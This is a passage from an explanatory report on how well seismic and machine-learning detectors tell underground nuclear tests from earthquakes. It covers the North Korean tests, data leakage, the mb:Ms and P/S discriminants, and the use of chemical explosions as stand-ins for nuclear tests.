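Moving from zero events to six is still a big improvement. As the previous section explained, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real event by *d*/*f*, where *d* is the chance of detecting a real explosion and *f* is the chance of a false alarm. If *d* lies between 0.61 and 1, the uncertainty about *d* changes that multiplier by a factor of at most 1.64. Six successes would therefore give good reason to take the detector's alarms seriously, provided that *f* is low. They would give less reason to trust its silence, because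 its chance of missing an explosion could be anything from zero to 39 percent.

The six tests can't be used to measure *f*, because a program that labelled every event as an explosion would also score six out of six. But there are enough earthquakes to measure false alarms well.

One could object that this calculation assumes we know nothing beforehand about whether a detector works. If a detector relies on the balance between P and S waves, there are already physical reasons to expect it to work, and six successes add to them. That objection seems fair for a detector whose workings we understand. It is less convincing for a network that may have learned to rely on something else in its training records, which the holdout set is meant to reveal.

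### Why six is a generous count

The bound of 0.61 depends on the six tests being independent, and they aren't. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (Kitov, 2021) places the last five within a circle about two kilometres across. The first was in a different mountain, about 2.5 kilometres from the second. The waves from all six therefore travelled through nearly the same rock to any given station. If that rock makes explosions easy to recognise, it did so for all six tests.

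The tests' seismic records look alike too. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) compared events by sliding the record of one along the record of another to see how closely they matched. The explosions matched each other better than they matched the aftershocks, though the 2006 test differed slightly from the rest. The CTBTO's analysts also noticed that the waves from the January 2016 test resembled those from the 2013 test.

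In the worst case, six successes at one site count as only one when judging how a detector would perform at a new site, and the lower bound falls to 0.05. Counting the two mountains separately would raise it to 0.22. The appropriate bound probably lies between these figures and 0.61, because the tests varied greatly in size. Voytan and colleagues estimate that the largest was more than 150 times as powerful as the smallest. A detector that recognised all six would have shown that it works over a wide range of sizes, though only at one site.

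It is tempting to escape the problem by counting records instead of explosions. If the 485 records were independent and a detector labelled them all correctly, the lower bound would be 0.994. But the records from one test share the same bomb, depth and surrounding rock, so whatever makes an explosion unusual affects all of them. Statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

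Here *N* is the number of records, *m* is the number per explosion, and ρ measures how strongly success on one record is correlated with success on another from the same explosion. With 485 records, about 81 per test, a ρ of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 54 independent records, a ρ of 0.5 leaves 12, and a ρ of 1 leaves six. The correction accounts only for what records of the same test have in common, not for the fact that all six tests were at the same site.

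Another problem is that anyone who builds a detector can try it on the same six tests, and people are more likely to publish good results than bad ones. If twenty detectors each had a true detection rate of 0.61 and made unrelated errors, the chance that at least one would detect all six tests would be 64 percent.

### How a random split inflates scores

The simplest way to split thousands of records into training and holdout sets is to shuffle them and set aside, say, a fifth. For the 2017 test, which has 131 IMS seismic records, this would put about 105 in the training set and 26 in the holdout set. The network would then be tested on an explosion it had already been trained on through those 105 records. It could score well by relying on features specific to that explosion, and the score would overstate how well it would do on a new one. Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage.

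Leakage gets worse when a dataset contains several cuts of the same recording. Kong and colleagues, as the previous section described, cut each explosion recording 21 times. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (2024) gives the figure for earthquakes as five cuts per recording. Not counting the repeated cuts, there were 8,479 explosion recordings and 34,677 earthquake recordings. A random split of the cuts would leave near-duplicates of practically every held-out explosion record in the training set.

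The remedy is to keep all the records of one test on the same side of the split. Even that isn't enough when tests are close together. A network trained on five North Korean tests and tested on the sixth would already have seen records from the same site and the same paths to the stations. Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, therefore divided their data by source location or test, and report an accuracy of around 90 percent. Holding out all six North Korean tests together, as Barama and colleagues did in 2023, avoids the problem at Punggye-ri, but the trial then covers only one new site.

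### Telling the tests from aftershocks and earthquakes

Seismologists have also tried simpler, physics-based discriminants on the six tests. Most of these compare P waves with Lg, which consists of S waves trapped in the Earth's crust. Explosions should have a higher P/Lg ratio than earthquakes.

Kitov and Rozhkov compared the six explosions with six small aftershocks of the last two tests. At four nearby stations, they measured the ratio of P waves travelling in the crust (Pg) to Lg waves in several frequency bands. As the frequency rose, the explosions' ratios generally increased while the aftershocks' stayed roughly level. At a station in Ussuriysk, Russia, the gap between the two averages reached 2.7. The ratios varied more among the explosions (standard deviation about 0.6) than among the aftershocks (less than 0.1).

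The explosions were therefore more than 20 of the aftershocks' standard deviations away from the average aftershock. Kitov and Rozhkov conclude that the chance of confusing the two groups is negligible. However, the Ussuriysk station was not working in 2006, so its figures come from five explosions, all at Punggye-ri. Explosions at other sites may vary a good deal more than these did. Kitov and Rozhkov also warn against extending their result directly to natural earthquakes in the area, because they compared the tests only with aftershocks.

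*Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (Walter, Dodge and colleagues, 2018) compared the tests with natural earthquakes, using a station in north-east China and correcting the ratios for the effects of distance. The six tests separated clearly from earthquakes in the Korean Peninsula, the Yellow Sea and north-east China. The comparison left out earthquakes whose waves had crossed the thin oceanic crust under the Sea of Japan. That crust can block Lg, so an earthquake there could look like an explosion because its S waves never arrived.

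The event eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test was a third kind of source, which seismologists think was the collapse of the cavity left by the bomb. Its P/Lg ratio separated it from the explosions but not from the earthquakes. Walter and colleagues could identify it only by also measuring the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency S waves. Tibi (2021), in *Discrimination of Seismic Events (2006–2020) in North Korea*, found the same ambiguity. By combining two kinds of P/Lg ratio, Tibi correctly classified all six tests and the earthquakes triggered by the last one. Tibi also identified two events in southern North Korea, in 2019 and 2020, as natural earthquakes.

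Even the labels of the "aftershocks" are disputed. Walter and colleagues prefer to call them probable earthquakes. Similar events had occurred by 2014, before the largest tests, and they did not become less frequent over time, as aftershocks normally do. A separate study led by Stephen Myers, one of Walter's co-authors, located them four to eight kilometres north of the test site. Kitov, who counted more than 100 by late 2021, attributes them to the slow collapse of rock above the cavities left by the last two tests and sees no sign of natural earthquakes around the site. The dispute makes little difference for a detector that only has to separate explosions from everything else, but it would matter to anyone who used these events to measure how often a detector mistakes natural earthquakes for explosions.

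An older discriminant, which compares Ms with mb, did less well on the same tests. Walter and colleagues note that this comparison, one of the CTBTO's screening rules, did not clearly separate North Korea's explosions from earthquakes. The rule has a physical explanation and has been used for decades, but seismologists learned of its weakness at Punggye-ri from real explosions there.

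## Whether a detector built on old tests works at a new site

All six North Korean tests took place at Punggye-ri, but the next secret test could be somewhere else. Seismologists use the word transportability for how well a method calibrated in one region works in another. Past tests are a poor guide to transportability because states carried out most of them at a small number of sites. Bowers and Selby (2009), in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, quote an earlier warning that the recordings of these tests are not a random sample of the signals that explosions can produce. They add that past testers buried their bombs deep enough to contain the radioactivity and gave little thought to whether anyone would detect the waves. A government breaking the treaty would think carefully about detection.

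### A rule that nearly removed a nuclear test

The comparison of body-wave and surface-wave magnitude, usually written mb:Ms, dates from the 1960s. The IDC turned it into a rule by drawing a straight line on a graph of Ms against mb. In 2009 the line was:

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

An event above the line has strong surface waves for its size, as most earthquakes do. At mb 5, for example, the line is at Ms 4.05, so an earthquake with an Ms of 4.8 would be well above it and an explosion with an Ms of 3.6 would be well below. The software screened out an event as natural if it was above the line by more than a margin for measurement error.

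For North Korea's 2009 test, the IDC measured an mb of 4.5 from 45 stations and an Ms of 3.6 from 15. At mb 4.5, the screening line is at Ms 3.43, so the test fell on the earthquake side. Only the error margin kept the software from screening it out as an earthquake. The 2006 test had also come very close to the line.

Koch found in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event* that the 2009 figure depended heavily on which stations contributed to it. Six of the 15 stations gave values 0.2 to 0.5 above the average, and seven gave values about as far below it. The six high values all came from stations west and north-west of the test site. Koch added seven more stations in that direction with usable surface waves and left out three with doubtful or unsuitable records, which raised the average to 3.74. Koch's 2010 conference abstract, *Analysis of Reviewed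 Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes*, concluded that with the extra stations the rule would most likely have screened the test out.

In 2009 the software kept the test on its list, so the rule did not fail. But this was partly luck, because the bulletin lacked measurements from seven stations that would have made the test look even more like an earthquake. Koch could not tell whether those stations recorded strong surface waves because of something about the explosion or because the rock under Eurasia carries such waves well.

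### Moving the line

The first two North Korean tests led the IDC to reconsider its screening, according to Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*. Three British seismologists, Neil Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers, then analysed the magnitudes of 409 past nuclear explosions and proposed a new line in 2012. Sianipar, Diansari and colleagues (2015), in *Discrimination of DPRK February 12th, 2013 Earthquake as Nuclear Test*, give it as:

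Ms = mb − 0.64

Three sets of measurements of the 2009 test show the effect of the change:

| Measurements of the 2009 test | mb | Ms | Old line at this mb | New line at this mb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC bulletin | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| Koch, with extra stations | 4.5 | 3.74 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| International Seismological Centre, 27 stations | 4.62 | 3.69 | 3.58 | 3.98 |

In every row, the test is above the old line and below the new one.

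The two lines cross at about mb 6.2, so the change makes little difference for an explosion as large as the 2017 test but matters much more for small ones. At mb 4.1, the size of the 2006 test, the old line is at 2.93 and the new one is at 3.46. The old rule was therefore most likely to miss the small explosions that a cheating state would prefer.

Some earthquakes that the old line screened out now stay on the list of possible explosions. An earthquake with an mb of 4 and an Ms of 3, for example, was above the old line but is below the new one. Any screening rule can keep every nuclear test on the list if it also keeps enough earthquakes.

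### An error that more stations could not reduce

Changing the slope of the line was not enough to save the 2009 test. Anderson and colleagues treat screening as a statistical test of the hypothesis that an event is an explosion. Their formula, with the average for explosions filled in, is:

Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(τ² + σ²/*n*)

The 1.4 is about how far an explosion's Ms falls below its mb on average. The number of stations is *n*, σ² is the variance of errors that differ from station to station, and τ² is the variance of errors that affect every station alike, such as those caused by unusual rock around the explosion. A high Z means the surface waves are too strong for a typical explosion.

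Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, apply the formula to the 27-station measurements in the table, with τ² set to 0.15 and σ² to 0.1. The top of the fraction is 0.467 and the bottom is 0.392, so Z is 1.19. About 12 percent of explosions would score at least that high, which is too many to rule out an explosion, so the test stays on the list.

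The formula commonly used at the time assumed that averaging over many stations reduces all the error. Dividing the whole variance, 0.25, by 27 shrinks the denominator to 0.096 and raises Z to 4.9. Fewer than one explosion in a million would score that high, so the software would have screened out a real nuclear test. This is the same mistake as treating 485 records of six explosions as 485 separate trials.

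How much we should trust these repairs depends on whether they work on explosions that were not used to develop them. *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, by Selby, Marshall and Bowers, lists their earlier studies of the 2006 and 2009 tests among its data sources, so both tests probably influenced the new line. The 2013 test was a fairer trial because it came later. Sianipar and colleagues measured its magnitudes themselves and found that it fell on the explosion side of the line.

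Anderson and colleagues calibrated their formula on 59 Soviet, Chinese and French nuclear explosions and 129 earthquakes and mining events. The formula then correctly classified the 2009 nuclear test, which they had left out of the calibration. This was formally a trial on a new site, but they already knew that the usual formula misclassified this explosion, and they had designed the new one to fix that problem.

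### Why the surface waves were too strong

In *Effects of Secondary Sources of Underground Nuclear Explosions on the mb:Ms Criterion*, Xu, Ni and colleagues used simulated seismograms to look for a physical cause. A large underground explosion damages the surrounding rock, and the motion of the damaged rock lowers Ms. A small explosion does less damage, so its Ms stays higher and it looks more like an earthquake. They put the dividing point between large and small at about mb 5. They report that mb:Ms failed on North Korea's first five tests but worked on the sixth, which caused extensive damage.

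If this is right, weak surface waves, which seismologists had thought were a feature of explosions in general, are partly a feature of explosions that break a lot of rock. Records from older test sites would not have revealed this if most of the explosions there broke a lot of rock.

Xu and colleagues count the 2013 test among the failures, although Sianipar and colleagues found it on the correct side of the new line. They can both be right, because an explosion below the line stays on the list, but its position does little to identify it if many earthquakes also fall there.

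Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, wrote that the physical basis of the rule was still not fully understood and proposed looking at explosive yield, depth and how strongly the rock weakens P waves.

### The ratio of P waves to S waves

The other main discriminant compares the sizes of the P and S waves in the same band of frequencies:

*D* = log₁₀(*A*<sub>P</sub> / *A*<sub>S</sub>)

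Here *A*<sub>P</sub> and *A*<sub>S</sub> are the amplitudes of the P and S waves. In an invented example, an explosion moves the ground at a station by 60 nanometres with its P waves and 15 with its S waves, so the ratio is 4 and *D* is 0.6. An earthquake that moves the ground by 20 nanometres with its P waves and 100 with its S waves has a ratio of 0.2 and a *D* of −0.7. A threshold at zero would separate the two events.

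The rock between the event and the station can distort the comparison. Suppose the earthquake's waves cross a region that removes half of the P amplitude and nine-tenths of the S amplitude. The station then records 10 nanometres of each, *D* rises to zero, and the earthquake looks like a borderline explosion. Seismologists therefore correct the amplitudes for the path, using a model of how waves fade in that region. They can learn much of what they need from local earthquakes, so they can use the method in a new region without first recording explosions there.

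The ratio works best above about two cycles per second (2 Hz). Based on early results from a series of chemical explosions in Nevada, Walter and colleagues suggest this is because of how explosions produce S waves. At lower frequencies, many of an explosion's S waves seem to start as P waves or surface waves that scatter off uneven rock near the source. If high-frequency waves scatter less efficiently, the explosion makes fewer S waves at those frequencies and is easier to recognise.

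Real nuclear tests at two very different sites support the method. P/S ratios separate Nevada's old nuclear tests from earthquakes in the western United States, and North Korea's tests from earthquakes in that region. In 1982 the United States set off a 138-kiloton bomb, code-named Atrisco, in Nevada. Eleven years later, an earthquake of the same magnitude, 5.7, struck nearby. At a station in Utah about 300 kilometres away, the earthquake produced strong S waves in the crust, while the bomb produced no visible ones.

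However, some Soviet tests that were unusually deep for their size did not stand out clearly. Several of North Korea's tests were probably also deep for their size, yet the ratio worked on them, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Walter and colleagues say that seismologists still have no model that predicts how strong an explosion's S waves will be.

Another discriminant, which compares low-frequency with high-frequency S waves, can separate earthquakes from nuclear tests in Nevada's dry, porous rock. At Punggye-ri, in North Korea, it helped to identify the collapse after the 2017 test but did not separate the explosions from earthquakes. A team with only Nevada's records could reasonably have adopted it, because many real nuclear tests supported it.

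### Neural networks in regions new to them

A neural network chooses its own discriminants, so its builders may not know whether it relies on something general, like the P/S ratio, or on something local. Kong and colleagues tested this with small chemical explosions and earthquakes from four parts of the United States:

| Region | Explosions | Earthquakes | Explosion records | Explosion magnitudes |
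|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada test site | 5 | 110 | 149 | 1.2–2.1 |
| Bighorn Mountains, Wyoming | 21 | 19 | 4,394 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Mount St Helens, Washington | 23 | 91 | 1,652 | 0.9–2.3 |
| Salton Sea, California | 41 | 70 | 2,307 | 0.6–2.1 |

Even a well-run catalogue can contain mislabelled events. Six of the 76 events near the Salton Sea that the US Geological Survey had listed as earthquakes were borehole explosions.

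The team compared three detectors. The first was a neural network that used 50 seconds of ground motion from one station, the second used only the P/S ratio between 10 and 18 Hz, and the third combined the two. Each detector scored how much every record resembled an explosion.

An operator has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision. A lower threshold catches more explosions but also flags more earthquakes. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the detector's performance. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen explosion record scores higher than a randomly chosen earthquake record. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

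When the test records came from the same regions as the training records, the network and the combined detector both had an AUC of 0.99. The P/S ratio alone had an AUC of 0.872, so given an explosion and an earthquake, it would rank them in the wrong order about 13 times in 100, compared with once in 100 for the network. This comparison favors the network because the team split the records at random, which allows data leakage. It may also understate how well the P/S ratio works, because seismologists usually average the ratio over many stations, and here each decision used only one.

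The team then trained the detectors on Nevada, Wyoming and Washington and tested them on California. Both detectors that used a network got significantly worse, while the P/S ratio alone got only slightly worse. The team repeated the trial with each region held out in turn, training the detectors from five random starting points each time. The combined detector did best in all four regions. The network had learned something useful that the ratio did not capture, but even with tens of thousands of records it had not learned all the useful information in the ratio.

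Some of the four trials are more informative than others. Holding out the Salton Sea tests a detector on 41 new explosions, but holding out Nevada tests it on only five.

AUC measures only the order of the scores, so it also doesn't show whether a threshold set in one region will work in another. If every earthquake in a new region scored 0.6 and every explosion scored 0.9, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but an operator who kept the old region's threshold of 0.5 would flag every earthquake. The operator would soon notice these false alarms and could raise the threshold. Without local explosions, though, nobody could check how many explosions the new threshold would miss.

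Kong and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of a record that most influence a network's output. Their network relied mainly on high-frequency P waves and low-frequency S waves, which is reassuring because a seismologist would examine the same waves. But the network may also have learned a quirk of the data. The important frequencies fell with distance for earthquakes but not for explosions, probably because the distant earthquakes in the collection tended to be larger. A network that relied on such a pattern could score well in these four regions but do worse in places where the pattern does not hold.

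The P/S ratio is useful only when the signal is clear. The team accepted a measurement only if the signal was more than twice as strong as the noise. For fainter records, one of their suggestions is to use the network alone, but that version performed less well in new regions.

### Trials with nuclear tests and quarry blasts

All of those explosions were chemical and tiny. Barama and Kong used nuclear tests instead. They took the global network that Barama and colleagues had tried on North Korea's tests and adapted it to stations roughly 550 to 2,200 kilometres from the source. The training set had 25,170 nuclear records and as many earthquake records, and the holdout set had 1,044 nuclear and 1,000 earthquake records.

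They also gave the network some measurements that seismologists consider informative, such as whether the first motion was a push or a pull and how quickly the P wave's tail died away. These made the detector slightly more robust. Accuracy was slightly lower at these distances than at greater ones, because the records vary more.

If errors were equally common among nuclear and earthquake records, the detector's accuracy of around 90 percent would mean missing about 104 of the 1,044 nuclear records and flagging about 100 of the 1,000 earthquake records. That false alarm rate is too high for a detector working alone on tens of thousands of earthquakes a year. Combining several stations would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

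Because Barama and Kong split the data by source location or test, two Nevada tests a kilometre apart could still end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. The result is therefore better evidence of how the detector handles new explosions than of how it handles new countries. In a related talk, *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning*, Barama and Kong (2025) also describe trying the detector on unusual explosions that might confuse it. Such trials are a better guide to how it would handle a secret test than another thousand ordinary records would be.

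In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) had more success outside the training region. They trained detectors on about 200,000 records from the Pacific Northwest to recognise earthquakes, explosions, noise and surface events such as avalanches and rockfalls. The best networks were more than 92 percent accurate both on local records and on records from outside the original collection, including 245 surface events from around the world. One network design did best on the local records and a different one did best on the others, so a team that chose by local score alone would not have picked the best detector for use elsewhere.

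This is encouraging for machine learning in general, but it is weaker evidence about finding nuclear tests. The worldwide trial used avalanches and rockfalls, and the team included only clear records from within 100 kilometres because more distant ones gave worse results. Most of the explosions were probably quarry blasts, and analysts had labelled some events as explosions partly because they happened near known quarries. The team put each event in either the training set or the test set, but blasts from the same quarry could be in both.

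### Working out the forces at the source

Seismologists can also remove the effects of the path first and classify what remains. They compare the recorded waves with waves simulated for different sources, and find the combination of forces that fits best. The result is a moment tensor, a set of six independent numbers that describes how the source pushed, pulled and sheared the rock. *Investigation of Full Moment Tensor Solutions for Earthquakes and Announced Nuclear Tests* presents this method as an extra tool for events that the usual screening methods leave uncertain.

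In 2024 Mark Hoggard of the Australian National University and colleagues published a new statistical method for sorting moment tensors into explosions and earthquakes. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* reports that it raised the success rate on 140 known American explosions from 82 to 99 percent, which would reduce misclassified explosions from about 25 to one or two. The team also analysed 1,149 earthquakes. The method identified all six North Korean tests.

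Most American tests took place in Nevada, so the 99 percent figure is largely a result for one site. If the same explosions helped to set up the model, the figure also partly measures how well the model fits the data used to set it up. The six North Korean tests are better evidence of how well the model works at a new site, although they add only one.

According to the Royal Astronomical Society, several existing methods failed to establish that the 2017 explosion was a nuclear test, but it does not name them or explain why they failed. Walter and colleagues, however, separated the explosion from earthquakes with P/S ratios, an older method, and Xu and colleagues found that another, mb:Ms, also worked. The other methods may have failed because they were designed for explosions that push more purely outward. In the models that Pasyanos used, none of North Korea's explosions was a pure outward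 push.

Moment tensors have their own problems in new regions. Walter and colleagues note that the method becomes difficult below about magnitude 3.5, where the longer-period waves it needs are hard to see. The method also needs a good model of the rock along the waves' path. If the model is wrong, an effect of the path can appear in the result as a feature of the source.

### How far physics can replace local tests

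The history of mb:Ms gives some support to people who think that only real events can show whether a detector works, because it took real explosions to expose the rule's weakness. In 2011 Anderson and colleagues, including Selby, called the physical basis of the rule "quite mature". Four years later Selby wrote that this basis was not fully understood, so an explanation that had seemed convincing for decades was still incomplete.

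Only a few tests were needed to reveal the problem. It takes many successes to show that a detector is reliable, but one explosion at a new site can show that a rule needs correcting. The first real event at a new site is therefore much more informative than its small share of the data suggests. No attack-warning system has been tested by a real attack, so a similar flaw in how it models one could go unnoticed until an attack happens.

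P/S ratios are the best argument for the opposing view, that physics can justify trust in advance. Seismologists had used them widely since the mid-1990s, and the ratios worked at Punggye-ri even though there had been no earlier nuclear test there to learn from. Kong and colleagues showed that the ratios also make a neural network more reliable in new regions. But this success depended on experience as well as physics. Bowers and Selby describe both mb:Ms and P/S ratios as methods with an empirical basis. Seismologists came to trust P/S ratios because they had worked on real explosions elsewhere, and still can't fully explain why the ratios work.

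The evidence therefore supports using physics to judge which detectors are likely to work at a new site, provided that real explosions from several sites confirm the physics. Relying on one discriminant is still unwise, however well physics explains it. Bowers and Selby conclude that no single method works every time, but that an intelligent combination usually identifies the source. For the 2009 test, the P/S ratio clearly indicated an explosion, while the surface waves looked slightly more like those of an earthquake. The IDC's screening does not weigh such evidence together, so if the surface waves had been slightly stronger, the test would have been dropped from the list despite a P/S ratio typical of an explosion.

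## Whether chemical explosions and simulations can stand in for nuclear tests

Nuclear tests are now so rare that seismologists can't wait for one to show whether a detector works in new rock. Instead they set off chemical explosions underground, or simulate nuclear ones on a computer, and use the records to train and test detectors. A detector built this way may fail on a real nuclear test if the stand-in differs from the real test in ways that affect detection.

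### Why nuclear records are scarce

Usable records of nuclear explosions are scarcer than the number of explosions suggests. In *the Nuclear Explosions Waveform Repository*, Oancea, Kung and colleagues (2025) describe an archive that lists all 2,157 explosions from 1945 to 2017 but has waveforms for only 1,109. Rodd and Price note in *Dataset Release and Quality Control Review of Livermore Nevada Network (LNN) Recordings* that few digital recordings exist from the decades when most testing took place. Older analogue recordings must be digitised before a program can use them.

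Researchers sometimes enlarge a training set by altering copies of the recordings they have. Barama and Kong made three versions of each nuclear recording by shifting the arrival of the P wave, so their 25,170 nuclear training records come from about 8,390 different recordings.

Most of today's stations are also newer than most of the tests. The great majority have never recorded a nuclear explosion at regional distances, roughly 200 to 1,500 kilometres, according to *A New Database of Digitized Regional Seismic Waveforms from Nuclear Explosions* (Richards, Sokolova and colleagues, 2014). To help fill the gap, the researchers digitised thousands of records from more than 200 Soviet stations.

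Records of small tests are the scarcest. The waves from a small explosion may fade before they reach distant stations, so seismologists need records from within about 200 kilometres. But most past tests were large and often exceeded the range of sensitive instruments. Pyle and Walter (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Emplacement Conditions on Explosion P/S Ratios*, looked for Nevada tests with usable records at nearby stations that had also recorded recent chemical explosions, and found one.

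### A kiloton of chemical explosive

The United States has carried out three main sets of chemical explosions for this research, all at its former nuclear test site in Nevada:

| Experiment | Shots | Rock | Size of each shot (tonnes of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Experiment, 1993 | 1 | Tuff (compacted volcanic ash) | About 1,100 |
| Source Physics Experiment, first phase, to 2016 | 6 | Water-saturated granite | 0.09–5 |
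| Source Physics Experiment, second phase, 2018–2019 | 4 | Dry alluvium (loose sediment) | 0.9–51 |
| Physics Experiment 1, from 2023 | 3 planned | Tuff | 16.3 |

The Non-Proliferation Experiment was an explosion of 1,290 tonnes of blasting agent 389 metres underground, according to *Comparison of chemical and nuclear explosions*. Its original purpose was to find differences between chemical and nuclear explosions. A government could pass off a secret nuclear test as a mining blast, so the US Department of Energy wanted a way to tell the two apart, according to IRIS's *Non Proliferation Experiment Product Chemical Kiloton Experiment*.

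*Regional seismic observations of the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Livermore NTS Network* compared the experiment's chemical explosion with nuclear tests of similar magnitude in the same tunnel complex, using the same four stations. The waves were remarkably similar between 0.5 and 5 Hz, and the explosion's P/S ratios also resembled those of nuclear tests. Above 5 Hz the chemical explosion had relatively more energy, but the nuclear tests varied so much among themselves that the difference may not have come from the explosive being chemical.

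This similarity would make it harder to expose a bomb disguised as a mining blast, but it also means chemical explosions could stand in for nuclear tests. The Livermore researchers suggested using chemical explosions to calibrate discriminants in regions that have never had a nuclear test. They meant a single buried charge. Quarries usually fire many charges in sequence, which produces a different signal.

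Formulas based on nuclear tests, however, overestimated the yield of the one-kiloton chemical explosion, putting it at 2.2 or 2.3 kilotons. If a network of stations can just detect a 500-tonne chemical explosion, the smallest nuclear test it could detect under the same conditions would be about 1,100 tonnes. A team that ignored this difference would think its network was about twice as sensitive to nuclear tests as it was.

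### Smaller shots in granite and sediment

One large explosion can't show how rock, depth and size each affect the waves. The Source Physics Experiment varied all three, mainly to learn how explosions produce S waves. In each phase, the team fired the buried shots in a single borehole and recorded them on the same network (Walter, 2025, *The Source Physics Experiment on Seismic Waves Generated by Explosions*). Within a phase, differences between two shots' records at one station therefore come mostly from the explosions and the rock around them.

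Pyle and Walter compared these shots with past nuclear tests less than six kilometres away and no more than 450 metres deep. Seven tests near the granite site and 54 near the alluvium site met these conditions. Four stations, about 170 to 410 kilometres away, had usable records of both kinds of explosion.

The granite shots had P/S ratios very close to those of the nuclear tests at every frequency measured. The alluvium shots also fell within the nuclear range, but that range was so wide that a poor stand-in might also have fallen within it. Only one of the four alluvium shots was clear enough to give ratios at all four stations over a broad range of frequencies.

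Hazebrook, a set of three simultaneous explosions in February 1987, was the only small nuclear test with usable records at nearby stations. Its magnitude was 2.2, about the same as the largest granite and alluvium shots. At stations 67 to 171 kilometres away, its P/S ratios agreed well with those of the granite shots, and its seismogram looked much like that of one granite shot. Hazebrook matched the granite shots better than the alluvium ones even though it took place in alluvium. The granite site was closer to Hazebrook than the alluvium site was, so the waves' path may have mattered more than the rock around the explosions.

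Chemical shots can also test conditions that past nuclear tests rarely covered. A large explosion needs to be deeper than a small one to be buried equally well, so seismologists use a scaled depth:

scaled depth = depth / (2*W*)^(1/3)

Here the depth is in metres, *W* is the chemical charge in kilotons, and the factor of 2 converts that charge to its nuclear equivalent. A shot of about 900 kilograms at 385 metres had a scaled depth of 3,156. A one-kiloton nuclear bomb would have to be buried more than three kilometres deep to have the same scaled depth.

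Scaled depth made little difference to the average P/S ratio, and even explosions on the surface gave similar ratios. This suggests a government could not easily defeat the method by burying a small bomb unusually deep, although the method worked poorly on some deep Soviet tests. Pyle and Walter caution that larger or deeper explosions may release stress stored in the rock, an effect their small shots hardly showed.

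The shots also showed that P/S ratios are less reliable for identifying explosions at short distances. Ratios at individual stations varied by about a factor of ten, and between roughly 30 and 80 kilometres the average explosion ratio fell close to the value expected for earthquakes. Averaging over many stations still separated the two, but a detector using one nearby station could easily mistake an explosion for an earthquake. Only one of the four stations in the Hazebrook comparison was in that range, so it is hard to know whether small nuclear tests generally behave the same way.

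### A mismatch in dry sediment

The evidence from ground motion close to the shots is less favourable. In *Chemical Explosion/Nuclear Explosion Equivalences and Differences as Identified in the Near-Field Data*, Steedman, Euler and colleagues (2019) used formulas fitted to old nuclear tests to predict how the motion would weaken with distance. The predictions worked well in granite but not in dry alluvium.

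Close to an explosion, the ground deforms permanently and the motion weakens quickly with distance. Farther out, the ground springs back and the motion weakens more slowly. In alluvium, this transition happened closer to the chemical explosions than to the nuclear ones, even after adjusting for yield, so the formulas predicted too little motion beyond that point. Steedman and colleagues took this as some evidence that chemical explosions do not fully reproduce nuclear effects in porous ground.

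This does not necessarily contradict Pyle and Walter. If a chemical shot makes both P and S waves larger by the same factor, the P/S ratio stays the same. The shot could then be a good stand-in for testing whether a detector recognises explosions, but a bad one for estimating the size of a nuclear bomb.

### Explosions in underground chambers

A government that wants to hide a test can set off the bomb in a large underground chamber, which greatly weakens the seismic waves, an effect seismologists call decoupling. *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes three chemical explosions designed to measure this effect. Each uses 13,580 kilograms of explosive, equal to 16.3 tonnes of TNT according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024).

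For the first shot, in October 2023, the team packed sand around the explosive so that its force passed directly into the rock. Stations recorded it at least 300 kilometres away. The team planned to fire the second shot in a half-dome chamber with a radius of 11 metres, and the third in one with a radius of 3.8 metres. Because the charge stays the same, the team can attribute most of the difference between the records to the chambers.

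By March 2025 researchers were using data from the first shot to check predictive models and detection algorithms (Arena, 2025, *Explosive evidence*). On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear security agency, NNSA (2026), announced a chemical explosion in the same tunnel, meant especially to improve detection of decoupled tests. The agency did not give the explosion's size, but its description fits the plan for the second shot. The United States alleges that China carried out a decoupled nuclear test in 2020. China calls the allegation unfounded (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*).

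Myers and colleagues chose this tunnel partly because its rock matches that of past nuclear tests, so they can compare the first shot with real nuclear records. The chamber shots are harder to check against nuclear records because states have rarely tested nuclear bombs in large chambers.

### Machine learning with chemical explosions

Barama and colleagues trained a network on nuclear tests, then tried it on chemical explosions from the Source Physics Experiment to see whether such explosions could serve as surrogates for nuclear ones. Their abstract does not report how the network classified them.

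A poor result would be hard to interpret. The granite shots had magnitudes of about 1 to 2, while Barama and Williams built the early version of the network around events of magnitude 3 or more. If the network classified the shots as earthquakes, the reason could be the chemical explosive, the small size or the faint records. Success would be more informative, because it would mean the network had learned something shared by large nuclear and small chemical explosions. Even then, shots from a single borehole would provide few independent trials.

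Someone who lacks nuclear records needs the opposite experiment, training a network on chemical explosions and testing it on nuclear ones. Kong and colleagues trained a network on chemical explosions in their four-region study, but the explosions they tested it on were also chemical. Chemical and nuclear explosions have similar P/S ratios, which gives some reason to expect that such a network would recognise a nuclear test. However, a network can also rely on features of the record that nobody has compared between the two types of explosion.

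### Simulated records

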